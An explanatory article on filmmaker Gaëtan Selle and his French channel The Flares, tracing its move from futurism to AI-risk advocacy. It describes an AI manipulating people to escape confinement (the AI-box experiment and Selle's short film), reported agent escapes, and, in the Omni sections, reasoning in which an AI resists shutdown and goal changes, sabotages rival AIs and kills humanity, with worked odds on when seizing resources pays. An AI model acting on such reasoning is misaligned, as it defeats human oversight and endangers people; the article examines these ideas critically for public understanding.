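# Gaëtan Selle and The Flares: explaining AI risk in French

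## From futurism to AI risk, about 2018 to 2025

Gaëtan Selle is a French filmmaker who lives in Australia. He co-founded The Flares, a French non-profit that makes videos and podcasts about the future of humanity, and he does most of the work on its YouTube channel. The channel first covered futurism, the study of where technology and society may be heading, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and suffering. Selle then took up longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and in 2026 he turned the channel mainly to the risks of advanced AI.

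Longtermists give special weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent later generations from existing. Many longtermists regard AI as a likely source of such risks. They are concerned about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. If alignment fails in a system much more intelligent than its makers, they may be unable to correct it afterwards.

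Selle says he has worked in France, London, New Zealand and Australia on short films, documentaries, music videos and commercials, and that his films have collected more than 10 awards and 80 nominations at international festivals. In his 2026 funding request, *Expanding Francophone awareness of AI safety through The Flares*, he describes the channel as roughly eight years old, so it started in about 2018. He also says that he handles the editorial direction, research, scripts, guests, interviews, filming, editing and publishing, while the other co-founder manages the newsletter and the website. The Flares has no other salaried staff. The channel's content therefore largely reflects Selle's own choices, and his essays are a fair guide to the thinking behind them.

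Selle's stated aim was to bring a general French-speaking audience material that was plentiful in English but scarcer in French. He did this partly by inviting English-speaking experts on to the podcast and captioning the whole conversation in French. By early 2023 his guests included Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the far future, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, and Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands. The channel therefore covered AI risk well before 2026, as one of several subjects that Selle listed at the time, including space and sustainability. Subtitles keep the expert's own words instead of a presenter's paraphrase, but French viewers have to read for an hour or so, which probably limits the audience to people who are already curious.

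### The 2022 essay on suffering and extinction

One of these conversations, with the British philosopher David Pearce, led to Selle's first post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the online forum of a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Pearce holds that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. According to the forum's entry on Pearce, his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, dates from 1995, and he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Selle's post, "The case to abolish the biology of suffering as a longtermist action", appeared in May 2022 and argued that Pearce's programme might also make the far future safer.

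Selle begins by observing that weapons let ever smaller groups do ever more harm. Someone with a sword can kill a handful of people, while an individual who engineers a pathogen in a basement might kill billions. He connects this trend with Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". If the trend continues, everyone's safety will depend on the motives of a few. Selle thinks hardly anyone who enjoys life would want to kill as many people as possible. He pictures a person who is delusional or in psychological pain, and he recalls Andreas Lubitz, the German co-pilot with a history of major depression who crashed an airliner into the French Alps in 2015, killing himself and 149 others. A state could try to stop such people by mass surveillance, but that may lead to totalitarianism, so Selle proposes to address the motive for killing instead.

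People tend to return to much the same level of happiness after good or bad events, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. That level varies from person to person, and a few people are cheerful nearly all the time. Genes explain part of the difference, so Selle argues that gene editing could in principle raise everyone's level. He accepts that hundreds of genes probably play a part, but names four candidates (SCN9A, FAAH, FAAH-OUT and COMT). He thinks tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 could well make these edits routine, in embryos or in people already born. He concludes that a population with a higher baseline mood would contain fewer people who want to destroy the world.

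That would lower existential risk directly. Selle adds that edits to the germline, the cells that pass genes on to children, would carry on to later generations, and that happy descendants would have little reason to put the genes for misery back. A generation might also lock in the abolition of suffering as a goal for thousands of years. He points out that the World Health Organization already defines health as "complete" physical, mental and social well-being, a standard nobody in history has met. He briefly mentions the fear of eugenics and of Huxley's *Brave New World*, but doesn't discuss the risk that a mistaken value, once locked in, would last just as long as a good one.

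How much the plan would reduce the risk depends on numbers that Selle does not supply. If *n* people have the means to end the world, and each has a probability *p* of using them, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million such people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that is about 63 per cent. Halving *p* lowers it to about 39 per cent, but it returns to 63 if technology then doubles the number of people with the means. To bring it down to 1 per cent, *p* would have to fall a hundredfold. Selle writes in one place that the share of people willing to end the world "should be reduced", and in another that such an act would become "unthinkable". A reduction is plausible, but it would only delay the danger if dangerous technology keeps spreading. The plan needs something close to "unthinkable", and he gives no evidence that this is achievable. A better mood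 might also do little about delusion, which he names as a likely cause, or about killers who act from ideology and are not especially unhappy.

Selle concedes that people may not agree to have their moods recalibrated, and that even if they do, it may not happen during the "period of perils" that humanity is living through now. The length of a human generation makes this timing a serious problem. An embryo edited in 2022 would reach adulthood in 2040, when most adults would have been born before such editing began. Editing people who are already alive would avoid the wait, if anyone learns to do it safely for something as complicated as mood.

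Selle's essay does not discuss AI, but one commenter on the post argued that AI safety probably matters far more for the long term than using biotechnology against suffering. The commenter cited an essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, and reasoned that machine intelligence will almost certainly replace biological life in the long run. The commenter did not defend this bold premise, but a weaker one is enough. If superintelligence arrives within a few decades, its goals are likely to shape the future more than the genes of people born in the meantime, whether or not it replaces anybody. Making people happier would not make a misaligned AI any safer, except by leaving fewer people who would misuse it on purpose. The commenter did think Pearce's programme could help make future AIs safer in one way, by improving our understanding of consciousness and of what makes experience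 pleasant or unpleasant.

Another commenter used a thought experiment to argue that suffering is the wrong thing to minimise. Suppose that every sentient being were an algorithm and its suffering a single number in memory. Someone then replaces the algorithms with ones that store half the number but produce exactly the same behaviour. The commenter asked whether this would halve the world's suffering or only change the units. One reply was that suffering could hardly be a number in memory. Another reader, who understands suffering as a felt need to change one's present experience, replied that removing it must alter behaviour, and gave the example of pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but do not mind it.

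The thought experiment is a weaker objection to Selle's position than to the view that only the total matters. His argument about extinction requires people to act differently. A change of units would leave every potential killer as dangerous as before, so it would not count as a success by his standard either.

### Three animated videos on longtermism

Selle was already working on a larger project when he wrote the essay. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, agreed to support three animated videos on longtermism in French, as part of an effort to produce material about effective altruism in major languages other than English. Selle wrote the scripts and was the creative producer. He worked with an illustrator who also did the animation, a sound designer who also composed the music, and a voice-over artist. They chose a 2D style and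 took about twelve months to make the videos. Selle announced the finished series on 27 February 2023, with English captions for forum readers who did not speak French.

*What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the best-known statement of longtermism and appeared while the series was in production. The Lifeboat Foundation reproduces a summary of its three central claims: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Most of the dispute is about the third claim. A person may agree that people in the year 3000 count as much as people today and still doubt that anyone can foresee what will help them, since the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace within decades. Longtermists usually answer that preventing extinction has a lasting effect, because no later generation could undo extinction. This reasoning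 also leads many of them to AI, because they think it could cause extinction within the lifetime of people now alive.

The summary comes from the description of an English-language video about that last claim. The Forethought Foundation had asked the video's makers for a video to mark the book's launch and gave them the book before publication. Selle thought French-speaking audiences lacked this kind of material.

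### "Escape Experiment" and the AI-box experiment

Selle also approached AI risk through fiction, which was closer to his trade. *Expérience évasion* (Selle, 2023), a film of just under fifteen minutes, follows an artificial intelligence that tries to escape onto the web in the middle of the night. It has to get past the brilliant programmer who created it and keeps it confined, and a janitor unlucky enough to be there. Selle shot the film in 2023 on a crowdfunded budget of around $3,000 and presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024 under its English title, "Escape Experiment".

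The idea comes from the AI-box experiment, a role-play devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. People often told him that a dangerous AI could be kept on sealed hardware, linked to the world only by a text channel to its programmers. He answered that a mind far above the human level would persuade someone to release it. When sceptics said they could not imagine anything that would persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself. The sceptic would play the gatekeeper in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and would receive a small sum if the AI was still in the box at the end.

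Yudkowsky played the first two rounds in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. He then wrote a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so the AI player may not win by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to type the words of release in answer to some other question. Gatekeepers may be as stubborn or illogical as they like, as long as they keep talking. Neither side may reveal their conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because a sceptic who read the transcript would say that the winning argument would never have worked on *him*.

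In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he won both rounds. People then began offering stakes of thousands of dollars, and he played three more rounds, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five are surprising if one thinks, as the gatekeepers in the first two rounds did, that no words could persuade them. But the evidence is thin. One man played the AI every time, the gatekeepers were few and had volunteered, and the secrecy that protects the result from hindsight also stops anyone from examining it. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal". If a human can talk a way out, a superintelligence presumably can too, so a win supports the theory. A loss hardly counts against it, because a believer can reply that a superintelligence would have done better.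 The early rounds do show that a firm resolution made in advance is not a reliable safeguard.

Selle's plot departs from the protocol in one respect, by including a janitor. Yudkowsky's rules assume a single gatekeeper with full authority to decide, and he sets aside the case in which security is so lax that a real AI could get out "by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone". The change clearly makes the film more dramatic and arguably more realistic, since a real laboratory employs many people and the AI would need to persuade only the weakest of them.

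Selle granted that the scenario might feel dated to some viewers. By 2024 companies were routinely connecting AI models to the web, so a model did not have to persuade anyone to get online. He defended the story as an illustration of human fallibility and psychological manipulation, and admitted that he had taken liberties to make it work in a short film. He expected some people to find it far-fetched and others to find it too tame. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. Such events make escape a less exotic subject than it was when Selle shot the film, although they involved hacking, while his AI has to manipulate people.

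Selle had asked the forum's readers whether the film gave an accurate picture of the risks, but nobody answered in the comments. His profile on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, mentions a first feature film in development, also about a superintelligent AI.

### The podcast in spring 2025

The Flares still covered much more than AI in its podcasts of April and May 2025. The first, on 12 April, was a 100-minute episode with Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon, essayist and entrepreneur, on the futures of artificial and human intelligence. A week later, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston discussed brain preservation as a means of suspending death. Sandberg returned on 26 April to discuss the far future, superintelligence and an economy beyond scarcity. On 10 May, Syd Lonreiro talked about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, which The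 Flares presented in the episode's title as a "Plan B" after death. Tom Bry-Chevalier followed on 17 May with cultivated meat and other alternative proteins.

Two of the five episodes have AI in their titles, and they account for 168 of the 370 minutes. Brain preservation and cryonics are classic transhumanist themes. Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells without slaughter, interests many effective altruists and also fits the concern with suffering that had drawn Selle to Pearce.

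Even the two guests on AI approached it differently, judging by what they said elsewhere that year. According to *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Alexandre asserted at a dinner debate in Paris business circles on 28 January 2025 that within a decade human intelligence would be a thousandth of that of advanced AI. He also spoke of a gain of one IQ point every 4.5 days, or about 81 points a year. An IQ score measures a person's standing relative to other people, on a scale with an average of 100, so a gain of 800 points over ten years has no clear meaning, and neither does a thousandth of an intelligence. AI systems have improved very fast since then, but a forecast in these units can't be checked. It also leaves out what such a system would be trying to do, which matters most for safety.

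Sandberg discussed that question at greater length. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from July 2025, he began with a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2030, then turned to life after scarcity and the physical limits on growth, such as energy and waste heat. He ended with the difficulty of designing reliable AI systems while everything around them is changing quickly and their developers may fail to coordinate. The Flares presented both ways of thinking about AI within two weeks that spring, with an hour on preserving the brain in between.

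The run of five episodes made up about half of the around ten that the podcast released in 2025. Selle was working on the channel part time, and he produced only one video essay that year, his term for a scripted and edited video that develops one argument.

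## The turn to AI safety in 2026

Selle had more time for The Flares in 2026 because a grant and a fellowship paid for some of it. In January the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave him $6,000 for six months, which Selle says covered about one day of work a week. He then spent two months full time at the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco, a residential programme for people who make videos and other media about AI safety. Before that, the channel had relied almost entirely on its founders' unpaid work. With nearly 80,000 subscribers, it earned roughly $500 over twelve months from crowdfunding and YouTube revenue combined.

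Selle calls the change of subject an "editorial pivot" and doesn't say whether it came before the funding or because of it. AI had been one of his themes for years, so the funders did not have to persuade him that it mattered. But both support work on AI in particular, and a channel that still split its coverage between cryonics, cultivated meat and the far future would have had a weaker case for funding from either.

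In describing its *Digital Media Accelerator*, a fund for creators, the Future of Life Institute accuses AI companies of racing to build general intelligence with no way to control it, and favours "Tool AI" that people can keep under control. Selle doesn't say whether his grant came from this fund. Viewers may reasonably want to know that an advocacy group paid for part of the channel's work, though $6,000 is a small sum and Selle had been worrying about existential risk since at least 2022.

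### The Frame Fellowship

Akshyae Singh, a former start-up founder who had moved to the San Francisco area to work on AI safety, set up the fellowship with Austin Chen. Singh (2026) writes in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that they believed the field had too few people who could speak to audiences outside it. They chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for the first cohort, which ran from January to March 2026. An advertisement for *The Frame Fellowship* promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend, production resources and sessions with established YouTubers such as Rob Miles. The support may not have covered everything, because another fellow, Sixsmith, used *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship* to ask donors for up to $12,500 towards travel and living costs. Selle left a comment supporting the appeal.

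The viewing figures of ControlAI, a British non-profit and one of the fellowship's partners, illustrate the case for paying creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber received 1.6 million. Creators like Selle already have an audience, which an organisation with expertise in AI may lack, and English-language campaigns can't easily reach his French-speaking viewers.

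Singh reports that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, with an estimated total of over seven million views. That is about 24 pieces per fellow and 27,000 views per piece, although a few very popular videos could account for much of the total. Singh was recruiting a second cohort and looking for donors when these results appeared. One lesson Singh drew was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning more videos, quicker feedback and clearer calls to action. This is sensible advice for a creator with eight weeks to improve, but it leaves open whether the videos changed what anyone thought. A few of Singh's examples go beyond views. One fellow, Michael Trazzi, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

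By the time of his funding request in spring 2026, Selle had made five video essays and five podcast episodes that year, compared with one video essay and about ten podcast episodes in all of 2025. If that took three and a half months, he was producing video essays about 17 times as fast as in 2025, but podcast episodes less than twice as fast. Most of the extra time went into scripted video essays, which require research, writing and editing that an interview does not.

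His audience grew more modestly. Selle says the channel started growing again and gained nearly 2,000 subscribers in two to three months, which he attributes to the greater output. That pace works out to between 8,000 and 12,000 a year, close to the channel's average of about 10,000 a year over the roughly eight years it took to reach nearly 80,000. So far, the new work seems only to have restored the channel's usual rate of growth after a slow period.

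### The METR graph

Of the new videos Selle mentions, the most successful explains a graph by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American research group. It had about 104,000 views by spring 2026 and was still gaining more. Singh lists it as "Explaining the METR graph" among five examples of the fellows' work.

The graph plots AI models by release date against their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR first needs a set of tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a skilled person. It then lets a model attempt them and fits a curve to the results, since models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

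*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as *t* increases. The time horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work, and the formula shows how much shorter the tasks must be to meet a higher one. If *b* = 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An 80% success rate might satisfy a company that can check each result and discard the failures, but where one failure would be a disaster, only the 99% rate is of much use.

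The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the model may need minutes or days for the same task. AI-Radar's *A viral and controversial graph* points out that the graph deals mainly with coding, so a one-day horizon does not imply that a model could replace a nurse or a negotiator for a day. Even in an office, much of the work involves vague instructions and results that nobody can score automatically.

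The horizon has nevertheless grown quickly. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models reached as much as 27 hours. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's own recent estimate is faster, at about 3.6 months per doubling. At that pace, the horizon would have reached 47 hours over the same 20 months.

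Part of the gap may come from a recent acceleration. But METR also obtained the 27-hour figure on a new and harder set of tasks, so the two endpoints are not quite comparable. If the trend continued for another twelve months, doubling every 4.2 months would turn 27 hours into about 196, or five working weeks, while doubling every 3.6 months would give about 272, or nearly seven. Neither is a safe prediction, because the trend may not last, and tasks that take a skilled person several weeks are slow and expensive to time.

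Another limit of the graph, for a video about AI risk, is that it shows only what models can do, not what they will try to do. A model that can work through a long task has more opportunity to cause harm if its goals are wrong, and people will find it harder to check every step. Whether its goals are wrong is a question about alignment, which needs other evidence. The graph can support a claim of urgency, because laws and safety methods that take years to develop may arrive too late if capabilities double several times a year. Predicting a catastrophe requires further argument.

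A graph like this suits an explainer because it makes the point in one picture, but the choice of scale strongly affects what viewers take away. On an ordinary scale, steady doubling looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply, which can look like an emergency. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the same data form a straight line and can look like business as usual.

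### The guests

The interviews also turned to AI risk. Selle names three of his guests: Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; Max Winga, who works for ControlAI; and David Krueger, an AI professor who started the non-profit Evitable. They are a much narrower group than the podcast's guests in spring 2025.

Krueger and Bourgon also appeared on English-language podcasts. On For Humanity, Krueger described moving from research on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, to public advocacy, and estimated that less than five years remained to change course. Krueger sees AI as a problem of governance and public awareness as well as a technical one, and thinks research alone will not solve it. Bourgon was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026),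 which also covered the power that a superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it.

If research alone will not be enough, somebody has to inform the public, and a channel like The Flares has an obvious role. Krueger is therefore a natural guest, but his argument also makes the programme look important. All three named guests come from organisations that warn about superintelligence, and ControlAI was a partner of the fellowship that Selle attended. Selle had other guests, whom he does not name, but a viewer who heard only these three would not have heard from researchers who accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it will escape human control.

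### Why French, and why Pause IA

Selle is more reserved than his guests. His funding request gives no date for the arrival of superintelligence and no probability of catastrophe, and he doesn't say what a law on AI should contain. He says that very few established creators make serious, accessible French-language work on advanced AI risk for a broad audience, and that he wants concern about the subject to become mainstream. He also hopes to shift the "Overton window", the range of policies that people regard as acceptable.

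He gives a political reason for doing this in French. Europe plays a major role in AI regulation, so a better-informed French-speaking public could influence how governments well beyond France treat these systems. The argument has some force, because European Union rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the Union, and France, as one of its largest members, has a large say in the Council and the European Parliament.

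The influence is indirect, though. A French viewer has to become concerned and contact a politician, who has to persuade others in Paris or Brussels, and the resulting rule has to change what a company in California does. The influence weakens at each step. Many French speakers also live in Quebec, Switzerland and West Africa, and they may learn just as much from the videos but have no vote in the European Union.

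In one of his main calls to action, Selle directs worried viewers to the website of Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. The site has tools for contacting elected officials in France. He describes the aim as turning concern into "concrete democratic action". This commits him to more than general education, because Pause IA advocates a particular policy.

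The international movement PauseAI asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately backed by a binding treaty. It holds that humanity should not build superintelligent systems until it knows how to keep them safe and under control. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* ("The feasibility of a pause") sets out how a pause might work. Governments would control computing power, much as they track materials for nuclear weapons. Very few companies can supply the necessary hardware, so a small number of inspectors could in principle monitor the supply chain. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC alone can manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs the most powerful processors for AI.

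ASML is Dutch, which supports Selle's European argument, though he does not mention this. The European Union has few of the leading AI developers, but nearly all such developers depend on ASML.

Pause IA cites as precedents the treaties on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, under which emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1986. It also cites human cloning, which some 60 countries banned wholly or in part after a non-binding United Nations declaration against it. Pause IA infers that separate national laws might be enough for other dangerous technologies too. These cases show that states sometimes give up a technology, but they are weaker evidence that states would give up AI. Industry found substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, and nobody was making large profits from human cloning. AI companies have enormous sums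 at stake, and governments see military value in their products. Pause IA replies that the abolition of slavery also went against entrenched economic interests. This is true, but abolition took generations and, in the United States, a civil war.

One part of Pause IA's case has become less convincing. The group argues that a worldwide agreement is not yet essential and that a pause in the United States, or even in California alone, could be enough for now, because China and the rest of the world seem to be far behind. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. With a public lead that short, a country that paused alone would soon lose first place to another. The proposal now depends much more on the treaty, which makes pressure on countries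 other than the United States more useful than under the original plan.

Pause IA also cites polls in which nearly 70 per cent of the public support a pause and more than 60 per cent favour a treaty banning artificial general intelligence. If these figures are roughly right for France, Selle's viewers need less persuading than one might expect. But saying yes to a pollster takes little effort, and many respondents may rank AI far below prices or health care when they vote. If so, the call to write to an official could matter more than the explanation before it.

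### The $60,000 request and a feature film

To keep going at the new pace, Selle asked donors on Manifund for $60,000, enough to work on The Flares full time for twelve months. The rate matches that of his earlier grant, which paid $6,000 for one day a week over six months. Most of the money would pay Selle, and the rest would cover software, hosting, subtitles, graphics and occasional production expenses. In return he promised podcast episodes and at least two video essays a month, with possible special projects such as a documentary or short films. In April 2026 the request was open for pledges, which Manifund returns to donors if a project misses its minimum goal.

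Selle presents the early months of 2026 as evidence of what full-time work would achieve, and warns that without funding he would probably have to return to a much more limited part-time model. The comparison with 2025 is persuasive about output, but it may overstate what money alone would do, because the fellowship also provided a studio, mentors and the company of ten other creators. Two essays a month is also more than he made in early 2026, when he produced five in three and a half months, or about one and a half a month, though he was not working full time throughout.

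The channel has had around eight million views in eight years, or a million a year. At that rate, $60,000 in donations would come to six cents a view. If all 24 essays did as well as the METR video, they would get about 2.5 million views, at a cost of a little over two cents each. But Selle presents that video as one of his successes, so most of the others would probably do less well.

None of these figures measures whether viewers changed their minds. A view may come from someone who left after a minute or who already agreed, and a subscriber may never watch the channel again. Selle's request includes no survey of viewers before and after a video, and no count of those who followed the link to Pause IA or wrote to an official. Even a successful appeal could produce small numbers. If one in a hundred of the METR video's 104,000 views led to a click, and one in ten of those clicks led to a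 letter, the result would be 104 letters, for a National Assembly with 577 deputies. Pause IA could count the clicks with little effort by using a tagged link.

There is occasional evidence of how viewers respond to the videos. JulienG had never heard of The Flares until YouTube recommended its video about a superintelligence called Omni, and responded with *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime* (2026), a long critique on a French free-software site. So the channel reaches people outside its existing audience, and at least one of them thought hard about the subject and was not convinced.

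Selle has kept up his interest in fiction. In early December 2026, his Manifund profile still carried an appeal for funders, producers and collaborators for a feature film he is developing. A feature costs far more than a short like "Escape Experiment" and would probably take years to finish, but it could reach people who wouldn't click on a video about a graph.

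## A video about a superintelligence that destroys humanity, and the objections to it

The Flares' video tells the story of Omni, a single superintelligence that destroys humanity. This summary of the plot comes from a critique that JulienG posted on LinuxFr on 7 June 2026. Omni grows, spreads everywhere and discreetly sabotages every competing AI, present or future. People choose to abandon the older models because those work less well. Omni pursues only "Valia", a state that JulienG likens to a digital feeling of happiness. Valia can be permanent, but humans don't know what it consists of. Omni wipes out humanity and, much later, spreads to the stars.

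Selle's short film "Escape Experiment" was about whether an AI could escape confinement, while the Omni story is about what an AI might do once nobody can stop it. The story's conclusion resembles that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours has also covered the book on YouTube, in English. Its *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) explains that its video team had touched on the argument in two videos before devoting the third to it.

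JulienG calls the Omni video very well made and praises its writing and images. He also thinks its introduction correctly presents Omni's behaviour as the result of how a system selects priorities, with no will of its own. But he objects that the story then treats Omni as a person with one coherent intention and relies on unstated assumptions.

### Instrumental convergence

The usual argument for a plot like this is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire more computing power, because both help it win games. Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent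 Will* (2012), listing self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as means that would serve almost any final goal. He also claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine may pursue a goal that people find pointless.

According to this argument, Omni has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because if they did, it would get no Valia. It also has a reason to stop them from changing its goal, because the later Omni would not pursue Valia. More energy and computing power would make Valia more secure. Rival AIs are obstacles because they compete for the same energy and computers, and humans are obstacles because they might switch Omni off or build another rival.

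In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a machine that seeks only a pleasant internal state would still have reason to act after reaching it, because it would gain from making its reward last and protecting the hardware that supplies it. One might otherwise expect the machine to sit still, like an addict, once it found that state.

The step from "humans are an obstacle" to "Omni kills them" is weaker than the others. Suppose that Omni has a 95 per cent chance of securing Valia if it leaves humans alone, a 99.9 per cent chance if it kills them, and no chance if it attacks and fails. Attacking is then the better choice only if it has less than about a 5 per cent chance of failing. An AI slightly cleverer than its makers would do better to wait or bargain. One that was almost certain to win would have little reason to hold back, unless it cared about people for their own sake. The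 argument therefore depends on a very large gap in power and on a goal that gives human lives no weight.

JulienG says the video never mentions instrumental convergence, which he regrets because he thinks the whole question depends on it. He learned the term from an AI model he used to proofread his post, and then revised part of his argument. He now accepts that a capable intelligence would probably try to preserve itself and accumulate resources, but denies that this proves there would be a single AI or that humanity would be exterminated.

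### One AI, or many

His main objection is that there would be many AIs. Companies would make smaller models to run robots, different jobs would need different models, and each robot would learn from its own surroundings until its picture of the world no longer matched the others'. Even what people call "an AI" today is usually a language model combined with other software, so he doesn't see where a single will could be.

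The last point proves little, since a company has no single place where its will resides either, yet it can pursue profit for decades. The state of the market is stronger evidence for his view. Raschka calculated that the best closed models have a three-month lead. At METR's recent doubling rate, that makes their time horizon about 1.8 times as long, which is hardly enough to eliminate all competition. But if AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to two weeks, the same lead would make it about 90 times as long.

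Having many AIs would not by itself protect people either. Even if none of them resembled Omni, they could compete for land and energy and leave humans less and less of both. JulienG partly concedes this when he writes that having multiple AIs would not necessarily be painless.

He then supposes that there is only one AI, and asks how it would survive a disaster or a power failure. It would need copies of itself, and the copies would need to agree. Engineers who run databases across several sites call this the consensus problem. If the link between two sites breaks, each half may act as if it were the real system and issue its own orders, a failure known as split-brain. Under the CAP theorem, no design can guarantee both consistency and availability while the link is broken. Suppose that site A records a change just after the link fails, and someone then asks site B for the current value.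 B can answer with the old value, which makes the system inconsistent, or refuse to answer, which means the system is not fully available.

JulienG thinks an agent that must survive no matter what is the least able to tolerate such a division. But he calls the theorem a compromise, not an impossibility, and a superintelligence could adopt the compromise that engineers already use. For example, five copies can follow a rule that at least three must agree before any of them acts. If the network breaks, at most one group can have three or more copies, so two groups never give conflicting orders, although a smaller group has to wait. Copying also makes survival much more likely. If each of three copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent.

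The rule settles who may act, but it can't stop copies from developing different aims, and JulienG's point about local experience is stronger here. Copies with the same goal may disagree about facts and still want the same outcome, but copies with different goals are rivals. How far their goals would diverge depends on whether each copy keeps learning separately or they all keep sharing the same internal settings.

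He also argues that an AI of the present type would need more than the whole planet's resources to understand the planet perfectly, so it would make mistakes and know that it did. This is an objection to Omni being all-knowing, but an AI in conflict with humans would only need to understand the planet better than they do. An AI's dependence on communication networks is a more practical weakness, at least while people control the cables and power stations.

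### Blurred goals and bounded goals

JulienG's most formal disagreement is with Valia. A modern model's goals come from training, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, rather than from developers writing them line by line. He describes the result as a tangle of preferences that shifts with each version, and even with each difficult situation. He sees no reason why such a tangle would behave like an agent with one fixed and unlimited aim.

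Soares draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he calls current systems "grown not crafted" and argues that this makes them unpredictable and hard to control. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), another interview with him, discusses the "alien drives" that may emerge from training. If nobody chose an AI's preferences, they may not include the survival of humanity.

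Both men are partly right. Instrumental convergence does not require a single goal, since money is useful even to someone who wants ten different things. JulienG concedes this when he points out that people, torn between hunger, sleep and distraction, still try to survive and to acquire the means to do so. Unstable goals are more of a problem for the plot, because Omni's plan takes years and an agent that wanted something else every week would not carry it out. An AI with many competing preferences might also have some concern for people, since models learn from human writing and developers reward them for being helpful. Even weak concern could be enough if the AI could spare humanity while giving up very little.

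JulienG also argues that an AI would have no reason to sweep humanity aside unless its goal were unbounded. If it could reach some state and then stop, he says, it would not seize resources. But an agent with a single task can still have a reason to take resources if it maximises its probability of success. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of completing the task, and more resources, such as extra computers to check the result, would raise this to 99.9 per cent. If taking them has no downside for it, it takes them, and can then try for 99.99 per cent. An agent that requires only 95 per cent already has more than it needs, so it stops.

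Both agents have the same limited task, so a bounded goal is not harmless in itself. How the agent decides it has done enough matters at least as much. Even the second agent is safe only if it also prefers the smaller plan, because a plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success also passes a 95 per cent threshold. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that an AI that settles for "good enough" might still choose a drastic plan for this reason.

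Supervision can change the result. If taking the resources carried a 1 per cent chance that people would notice and shut the agent down, its chance of success would be 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.9 per cent. Even the maximiser would then leave the resources alone, because it started with a 99 per cent chance. JulienG suggests similar safeguards for vital systems, including isolation, simpler software with predictable behaviour, and buttons that only humans press.

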